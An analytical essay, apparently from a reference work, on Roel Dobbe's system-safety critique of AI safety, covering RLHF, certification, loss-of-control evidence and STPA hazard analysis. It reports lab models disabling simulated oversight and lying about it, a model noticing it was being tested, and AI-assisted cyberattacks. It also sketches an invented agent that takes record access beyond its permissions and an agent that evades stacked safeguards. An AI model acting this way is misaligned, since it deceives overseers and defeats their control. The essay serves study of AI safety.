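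An invented example shows how much the procedure matters. Suppose a million families receive a benefit and 0.5% of them, or 5,000, commit fraud. A model classifies 99% of the fraudulent families and 99% of the innocent ones correctly. It flags 4,950 fraudulent families, but it also flags 1% of the 995,000 innocent ones, or 9,950. About two thirds of the families it flags are therefore innocent, even though the model is 99% accurate.

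One agency stops payments as soon as the model flags a family, while another keeps paying until an official has found evidence and the family has had a hearing. Suppose these steps clear 98 of every 100 innocent families flagged. The table compares these two agencies with a third, whose model is right 99.9% of the time but which still stops payments as soon as a family is flagged.

| Model and procedure | Innocent families flagged | Innocent families who lose payments |
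|---|---|---|
| 99% right, payments stop at the flag | 9,950 | 9,950 |
| 99% right, evidence and a hearing first | 9,950 | 199 |
| 99.9% right, payments stop at the flag | 995 | 995 |

With these numbers, the hearing protects more innocent families than a model with a tenth of the errors would. But the agency has to investigate 14,900 cases, and it keeps paying the fraudsters while it does so. The protection also depends on the model being fairly accurate. If it were right only 90% of the time, it would flag 104,000 families, and overworked officials might start approving its flags without checking them.

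### The curse of flexibility

Steel and concrete limit how complicated a bridge design can be, but software has no such limit, so programmers can keep adding functions until nobody can work out how the program will behave under all conditions. Leveson calls this the curse of flexibility. She writes that the worst problems arise when "nobody understands what the software should do or even what it should ...". She cites a study of 387 software errors found in testing for the Voyager and Galileo spacecraft. The errors that threatened safety came mostly from flawed requirements and misunderstandings about how the software connected with the rest of the craft, and less from coding mistakes.

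Dobbe considers generative AI the "epitome" of this curse. Before anyone can declare software safe, they must establish what it must never do, which depends on where people use it. Detailed advice about lethal doses may be fine in a tool for toxicologists but terrible in a companion app for teenagers. A general-purpose model has no settled use, so nobody can list all its requirements, and nobody understands its inner workings well enough to check whether it meets them. Companies that build products on the model know even less, because its developer usually doesn't let them examine those workings. In the AlgoSoc essay, Dobbe concluded that nobody can vouch for the safety of such software, so a "safe frontier model" is an oxymoron.

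The slogan combines two arguments that do not fit together well. If safety belongs only to whole systems, a model on its own is neither safe nor unsafe, so Dobbe can't derive his other phrase, "unsafe-by-design", from the point about the valve. He needs the curse of flexibility for that, which is a claim about how hard a model is to specify and check. That difficulty comes in degrees and could shrink as researchers learn more about how models work. His qualified answer from 2025, that general-purpose AI is fundamentally unsafe "in some ways", is easier to defend.

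In the 2025 brief, Dobbe wrote that for many safety-critical purposes, the logical choice may be to avoid general-purpose AI and build simpler models or other solutions that engineers can analyse properly. This is sensible where a simpler tool can do the job. A grid operator who needs to forecast demand, for example, has little reason to use a general-purpose model. But simpler systems can also be unsafe. The tax authority's system, which had limited capabilities and a single purpose, helped to ruin families.

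### Training on human feedback

Dobbe and six co-authors made a related argument against relying on human feedback to make chatbots safe. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rank a language model's answers, usually by how helpful, harmless and honest they seem. Engineers train a second model, the reward model, to predict these rankings, then adjust the language model so that its answers score highly.

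In *AI Alignment through Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback?*, Dahlgren Lindström, Methnani and colleagues (2024) called this technique "woefully insufficient" for safety. Their journal version, *Helpful, harmless, honest?* (2025), has "deeply insufficient" instead. Both versions accept that the technique has improved language models but dispute that it makes them safe.

Much of their criticism concerns the ratings. One influential team of developers wrote that it mostly let its raters interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit. When raters pick the less harmful of two answers, both may be harmful. Raters also judge a text in isolation, though much of the harm from language models arises only when somebody acts on the text in a particular setting.

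Raters' preferences can also bring the three aims into conflict. People tend to prefer answers that match their own views, sometimes even when those answers are wrong, and reward models tend to score such answers higher too. Training on these preferences encourages sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with the user. Dahlgren Lindström and colleagues connect this to the curse of flexibility, which is covered in a part of the paper that Dobbe wrote. They doubt that any amount of feedback can make a system meant for every situation reliably distinguish cases where agreeing is helpful from cases where it is dangerous, such as when a user is thinking of suicide.

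The paper is less convincing on honesty. It says that language models can't introspect, so "I'm not sure" is just likely text and does not reflect the model's actual confidence. It states this without qualification and includes no experiments to test it. Some experimental evidence supports the paper's broader doubts about the technique. *Aligning to What?* (2024) applied several forms of preference training to one small model, Llama 3 8B, and found that biases against African Americans mostly got worse or stayed about the same. This test is too narrow to tell us much about the far larger models of 2026.

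The authors still want developers to use feedback. They recommend, for example, a newer method in which raters see the simulated consequences of an answer before they judge it. In Dobbe's terms, feedback can make a model more reliable, but only an analysis of how the model is used can support a claim that the system is safe.

### Should anyone certify a model?

If a model can't be safe by itself, a safety certificate for it would be misleading. Dobbe wrote in the AlgoSoc essay that certification or licensing will "never" resolve the safety problems of frontier models. He expected such measures to help companies keep their products secret while giving them no incentive to worry about the risks that appear when the products are used.

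Dobbe compared OpenAI to the Peanut Corporation of America, whose products caused a salmonella outbreak in 2008 despite a certification system. By Dobbe's account, when tests came back positive, the chief executive, Stewart Parnell, ordered staff to retest until they got a negative result, and the company reused old negative results to hide new positive ones. Nine people died, and in 2015 a court sentenced Parnell to 28 years in prison. Dobbe thought AI companies might likewise retest their models for misinformation or hate speech until the results suited them.

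The comparison is a good argument against letting companies judge the safety of their own products, but a weak one against testing, because the salmonella tests came back positive and Parnell concealed the results. An inspector who took her own samples could have stopped the shipments. Peanuts are also an awkward example for the view that safety depends on use, because a contaminated batch is dangerous in peanut butter, biscuits and ice cream alike, and an inspector can detect the contamination without knowing who will eat it.

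System safety is compatible with certification. Leveson's description of the discipline, which Dobbe quotes in his 2025 brief, includes the "certification and licensing of critical employees and systems". Her book has a chapter presenting SUBSAFE, the US Navy's submarine safety programme, as a success, and it covers both a submarine's first certification and the work of maintaining it. Dobbe told Computable in 2023 that hospitals and grid operators should be able to develop their own tools and have them certified against meaningful standards, not only those that large companies propose.

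These statements are consistent if Dobbe's objection is to certifying a model apart from its use. An AI tool in a hospital has known users, patients and procedures, so an inspector can ask what happens when it is wrong. The 2025 brief supports this reading, since in it Dobbe criticised one-size-fits-all certificates for general-purpose AI and said that technical product standards would never be sufficient, but wanted to add to those standards rather than abolish them.

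Leveson and Thomas (2023) make a similar argument in *Certification of Safety-Critical Systems*. They argue that certifying large, complex software after it is finished is no longer practical, because most current methods date from a time when parts were mechanical and are designed to find failures. They call for new approaches to certification, with safety designed in from the start.

A component can also be certified for a class of uses, which is a middle way between certifying it alone and certifying a complete system. Shape of Code's *A safety-critical certification of the Linux kernel* (2025) reports that a Linux-based operating system for cars had been certified for a class of uses that includes controlling brake lights. Linux is general-purpose software too, so generality alone doesn't make such a certificate impossible. But nobody can yet read a large language model the way engineers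 can read Linux's code.

Defenders of model testing also reply that a model keeps some dangerous abilities in every use. If a model can guide a novice through making a pathogen or breaking into a power company's network, it has that ability whether a bank or a school installs it. Safeguards around the model may block the ability, but the people who design them need to know that it exists. Dobbe and his co-authors want the field to resist the idea that frontier models have inherently "dangerous capabilities". Yet Leveson's definition of a hazard rather supports the testers, because engineers who apply it must assume the worst conditions, and for a model with millions of users these include somebody who wants to do harm.

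Passing a test is much weaker evidence than failing one. Boeing argued to regulators that a new subsystem in its 737 MAX was acceptable because it had performed well in a military tanker, as Kroll and colleagues recount. But the subsystem worked differently in important ways in the MAX, the company did not tell the pilots, and a series of fatal accidents followed. If an AI model helps a tester design a weapon, it needs strong controls wherever people use it. But a refusal is evidence only of how the model behaves under test conditions, so a hospital that wants to rely on it still has to find out what happens on its own wards.

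## Can system safety deal with the loss of control that others fear?

In their exchange of November 2023, Dobbe saw no scientific evidence for extinction by AI, but Meindertsma thought imaginable scenarios were reason enough for precaution. Van Heezik mentions surveys in which AI developers put the chance of extinction at 10% to 30%. Meindertsma added that the danger does not depend on superintelligence, because an AI that finds security holes better than a good hacker would let anyone write a virus that knocks out most of the world's devices.

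### The evidence at the end of 2026

Observed misbehaviour, expert estimates of the risk and a demonstrated route to extinction are different kinds of evidence. Most of the new evidence since 2023 is of observed misbehaviour, and Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) collected much of it in the second International AI Safety Report, published in February. In laboratory experiments, models told to achieve a goal "at all costs" disabled simulated oversight mechanisms and then made false statements about what they had done. But models that do such things typically fail in basic ways or get caught, and the report concluded that current systems lacked the abilities to cause a loss of control.

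Their evidence runs only to December 2025, and one of their reasons has since weakened. They noted that AI agents could reliably finish some programming tasks that take a person half an hour, but failed on longer ones. By late 2026, the best models often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

Bengio and colleagues were reassured by what models could not yet do, and were unsure whether current safeguards would work on more capable ones. In system safety terms, the system was safe because one component, the model, was weak. Tests may not reveal when the model is no longer weak. Casper and Mindermann (2026), in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, describe a test of Anthropic's Claude 4.6 by Apollo Research, an outside evaluator. The model often remarked that it seemed to be in a test, and Apollo concluded that its results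 could not provide reliable evidence of alignment. This supports Dobbe's view that controls deserve more attention, but people who fear more capable models have been raising the same problem.

Expert estimates are much weaker evidence, because a judgement such as a developer's 10% chance of extinction can't be checked against a record of similar cases. Bengio and colleagues found that experts disagree: some consider extinction plausible, while others think AI will never develop the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch it in time.

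Nobody has demonstrated a route to extinction. Casper and Mindermann write that the laboratory results are early evidence about particular abilities, not evidence that current systems can cause a full loss of control. If this is what Dobbe meant in 2023, he is still right. His stronger remark, that only science fiction offers any proof, is harder to defend now that some of the abilities a loss of control would require exist in laboratories. Meindertsma was wrong, at least about timing, when he thought in 2023 that an AI with the potential to end humanity might exist within a year.

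In Dobbe's own discipline, analysts study hazards without waiting for proof of this kind. Their main method, Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), builds on Leveson's work, and *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) describes it as forward-looking. Analysts start from the losses people want to avoid and work out how the system could cause them, ideally before it is built. Meindertsma's appeal to imaginable scenarios is closer to this practice than Dobbe's demand for evidence. But imagining a loss is only the start, because an STPA analyst also has to trace a path from somebody's action to that loss.

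### An AI better than a good hacker

Later evidence supports Meindertsma's remark about hacking. Casper and Mindermann reported that, by July 2026, new models had raised the number of real vulnerabilities people found in some critical software by more than 1,000%. In 2025, attackers used an Anthropic model for a largely automated series of cyberattacks, and the company's later Claude Mythos Preview was considerably more capable. Scientists broadly expected such abilities to spread within months, partly through models that anyone can download. Downloadable models were an estimated three to twelve months behind the most capable ones on common benchmarks, depending on the ability measured.

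AI now finds security holes on a scale that good hackers did not manage. The rest of Meindertsma's scenario, in which someone uses AI to disable most of the world's devices, has not happened. Defenders can use the same models to find and close holes, and Bengio and colleagues were uncertain whether attackers or defenders would gain more.

Meindertsma's scenario doesn't require a loss of control, because the AI does what a criminal tells it to. A crippled internet also wouldn't by itself end the human species, so Meindertsma prefers to talk about "catastrophic risks". Dobbe's objection that extinction lacks evidence does not apply to those risks.

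### The atomic bomb and the hammer

Dobbe objected to relying on alignment because he doubted that anyone can build safety into an AI system. He told van Heezik that there is no safe atomic bomb, or even a safe hammer, because safety depends on how people use them. He accused the x-risk movement of pushing aside what system safety engineers already know about this.

The two comparisons lead to different policies. Shops sell hammers to anyone, because a misused hammer harms few people and the law can deal with the culprit afterwards. No government lets people buy atomic bombs, however careful they promise to be. Dobbe is right to concentrate on how advanced AI is used if it is like a hammer, but if it is like a bomb, the lack of a safe version is a reason not to build it. People who campaign for a pause agree with Dobbe that nobody can make a safe superintelligence, and conclude that nobody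 should build one.

The principle that safety belongs to the whole system therefore counts against relying on alignment alone to deal with existential risk, but it has no bearing on how large that risk is. It may even give more reason for concern, because managing a technology through its use only works if somebody controls that use. Bengio and colleagues point out that once developers publish a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, they can't recall it, and other people can run it where nobody is monitoring it.

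In *ASI existential risk*, Michael Nielsen (2025), a researcher at the Astera Institute, shares Dobbe's doubts about alignment but is deeply worried about extinction. He was not replying to Dobbe. He thinks the danger lies in the power that superintelligence would confer, whether people or runaway machines use it. He asks whether there is a "recipe for ruin", meaning a cheap technology that could end humanity. If there is, superintelligence might find it far sooner than human scientists would, and an AI that faithfully obeyed the wrong person would still be dangerous.

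Nielsen's main example is Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese doomsday cult that had more than 10,000 recruits by the mid-1990s, some of them trained scientists. Its leaders tried to bring about the apocalypse with chemical and biological weapons, and killed dozens of people. Nielsen fears that AI would supply the competence such groups have mostly lacked. A well-aligned model would refuse to help them, but armies, intelligence agencies and criminals would build or modify their own. He even thinks alignment research can increase the danger, because it makes AI easier to sell. Training on human feedback made ChatGPT polite enough to succeed, and its success set off a race.

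Nielsen thinks the best objection is that institutions would step in. Governments could control laboratory equipment, screen orders for dangerous genetic sequences and send in the police. Dobbe recommends this kind of system-level defence, and Nielsen grants that dealing with problems as they arise has worked for thousands of innovations. But he doubts that institutions can keep up with superintelligence.

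Nielsen admits that his argument has an obvious gap, since nobody knows of a recipe for ruin and much of the reasoning depends on toy models. He compares the dispute to early climate science, in which Arrhenius and Ångström reached opposite conclusions because they trusted different simple models. But if Nielsen is right, Dobbe's criticism of alignment gives us more reason to worry about extinction.

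### Overseeing a very capable AI

Researchers have begun to apply STPA to AI. *From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024) uses it to develop a hazard analysis guideline for AI systems, and *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) applies it to the most capable models. Two later papers, *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) and *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, apply it to loss of control itself. So at least some people who study loss of control have taken up the knowledge that Dobbe said the movement ignored.

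The method has four steps. Analysts first list the losses they want to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. Next they draw a diagram of the controllers of the process, which can be people, teams, programs or AI agents, showing the commands each can give and the feedback it gets. Then they ask how each command could be unsafe, and finally what could cause that.

Take an invented case in which an AI agent maintains the software of a group of hospitals and an engineer can pause it. The third step might produce this list:

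| How the pause can be unsafe | Example |
|---|---|
| The engineer doesn't use it | The agent gives itself access to patient records and carries on working |
| The engineer uses it and this causes harm | The agent stops halfway through an update to the drug dosage system |
| It comes too early, too late or out of order | The agent has already sent the records elsewhere |
| It ends too soon or lasts too long | The engineer restarts the agent before anyone has removed its access |

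Suppose the agent takes two actions a second, and the engineer needs five minutes to read an alert and decide what to do. The agent takes 600 actions in that time. Even if the pause button works and the engineer makes no mistake, the pause may come too late. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* identifies this difference in speed as particularly hard to overcome. A more attentive engineer would help little, but requiring a person's approval before the agent can change its own access would help more.

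The fourth step includes the engineer's process model, which is her picture of what the agent is doing. Bengio and colleagues report that models have become better at telling tests from real use. If the engineer trusts the agent because it behaved well in tests, she may be in the same position as the ferry captain who thought his doors were shut. Her picture may also come from another AI system, since developers increasingly use AI to supervise AI. Casper and Mindermann warn that people may then struggle to understand and verify the oversight.

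Bengio and colleagues' own account of loss of control is compatible with this kind of engineering. They think loss of control would require an AI with the necessary abilities, a tendency to use them harmfully and a setting that gives it the opportunity. The setting depends on how critical the systems around the AI are, what resources it can reach and what it has permission to do. Organisations decide all of these, and can do so cautiously without first settling whether the model is aligned.

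The same report also describes a passive loss of control, in which people rely on AI for so many important decisions that they are no longer in control. Dobbe had a similar fear in 2023, that public institutions were losing control to the software of large technology companies, though he worried more about the companies than their software.

### A component that works against its controllers

Ordinary hazard analysis deals with stuck valves and other broken parts, parts that interact badly, and people who make mistakes. Those who fear superintelligence worry about a part that may work against its controllers and try to mislead them. This is the best reason to doubt that system safety can deal with the loss of control they fear.

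Such a component could distort the feedback that its supervisors depend on. It would also make a combination of safeguards less effective. If three safeguards each miss one dangerous action in ten, and their failures are independent, together they miss only one in a thousand. But an agent that knows what each safeguard misses could choose an action that gets past all three.

System safety can help with the loss of control that others fear. According to Casper and Mindermann, its assessments cover insider threats as well as human error and technical failure. A bank assumes that an employee may steal, so it limits what each one can do alone. Companies can treat AI agents the same way, and this is clearly worth doing with the models of 2026.

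This approach works as long as analysts can foresee roughly what the insider might try. A superintelligence would be better at getting around the constraints than the analysts are at anticipating how, and Nielsen points out that it might do something decisive that nobody could predict. STPA can't give anyone confidence in such a system. It can still lead to a decision, because Leveson's definition of system safety includes eliminating hazards as well as controlling them. If the analysts can't find constraints that would hold, the engineering answer is to not build the system. Dobbe's method would then lead him to the same conclusion as the campaigners for a pause.

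### Teams of AI agents

Dobbe's more general claim, that safety depends on how a system is organised, also applies to AI agents that work together. Casper and Mindermann want system safety assessments to cover the risks that emerge when several AI systems and people interact. Suppose one agent writes a change to a bank's payment software, a second tests it and a third installs it. Each may proceed as if another had checked how a failure would affect customers, so none of them checks. The bank could make one agent or a member of staff responsible for that check.

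This remedy, which any building site manager would recognize, changes how the team works and leaves the models as they are. Testing each agent alone would miss the problem. But the agents in this example neglect safety without trying to defeat it. A checking agent would offer no protection if it shared a hostile aim with the rest of its team.

### What became of Dobbe's criticisms

In his February 2025 brief, Dobbe welcomed the first International AI Safety Report's call for system safety approaches, but noted that it came at the start of the chapter on managing risks and was missing from the executive summary.

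He also thought the glossary defined a system too narrowly. Its definition covered one or more AI models plus components such as a user interface or a content filter, but left out the users and their organisation. Anyone who accepts that definition will overlook remedies such as training the operators, changing a work procedure or banning a use. The glossary defined safety as avoiding harmful outputs, but its examples included misuse and costly malfunctions, which Dobbe saw as an opening for a broader view. He also objected to the phrase "unintended harm". A user may not foresee a malfunction, but developers can once they know about it, so he wanted developers to bear the responsibility.

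Two international documents from 2026 show how far these points got:

| Dobbe's criticism | Bengio and colleagues, February 2026 | Casper and Mindermann, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| "System" leaves out people | Still models plus other components, such as a chat interface | The wording Dobbe criticised, unchanged |
| "Safety" means avoiding harmful outputs | Now means being unlikely to cause harm through misuse or malfunction | Not in the list of terms |
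| System safety is missing from the summary | Still missing, but one of 14 listed methods of risk analysis | Has its own section, and the guide for policymakers calls it relevant to every area |

The new definition of safety is an improvement, because AI can contribute to harm even when each output looks acceptable. But it defines safety as a property of a "system" that contains no people, so Dobbe's main criticism still applies.

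Bengio and colleagues list Dobbe as an informal reviewer and cite a paper he co-wrote. This does not mean that he endorses the report or that his comments changed it. His ideas could also have reached the report through Shalaleh Rismani, one of its four core writers and his co-author on the hazard analysis guideline. Hinton, whom Dobbe had called wilfully blind, was a senior adviser.

In one respect, the second report is further from Dobbe's position than the first. It covers only "emerging risks" from the most capable AI, and leaves out bias, environmental damage, privacy and copyright, which the first report covered. It is meant to complement other work on these subjects, including that of a United Nations panel, but Dobbe's complaint about neglected harms still fits it better than the first report.

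The Singapore Consensus is closer to Dobbe's thinking. Its contributors include people from the Future of Life Institute and the Center for AI Safety, the two organisations that published the warnings of 2023. In its section on system safety, it argues that when a company discovers alarming behaviour in its AI, the risk depends largely on whether the company has a process for responding or plays the problem down. It is therefore hard to argue that the x-risk movement as a whole pushes system safety aside. However, the Consensus is only a research agenda, and Casper and Mindermann report that audits of system and organisational safety are still uncommon.

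Dobbe also hoped to influence the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which helps companies comply with the AI Act. He objected that the drafters had assigned technical and non-technical measures to separate working groups, one of them chaired by Bengio, even though safety depends on how these measures interact. He proposed system safety as a blueprint for measures to supplement product standards, but did not suggest specific clauses.

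More than two dozen companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, had signed the Code by December 2025. According to Bengio and colleagues, it deals with who inside a company is responsible for managing risks. Dobbe wanted organisational measures of this sort, but a company can put somebody in charge of risk without examining how a hospital or a tax office uses its model.
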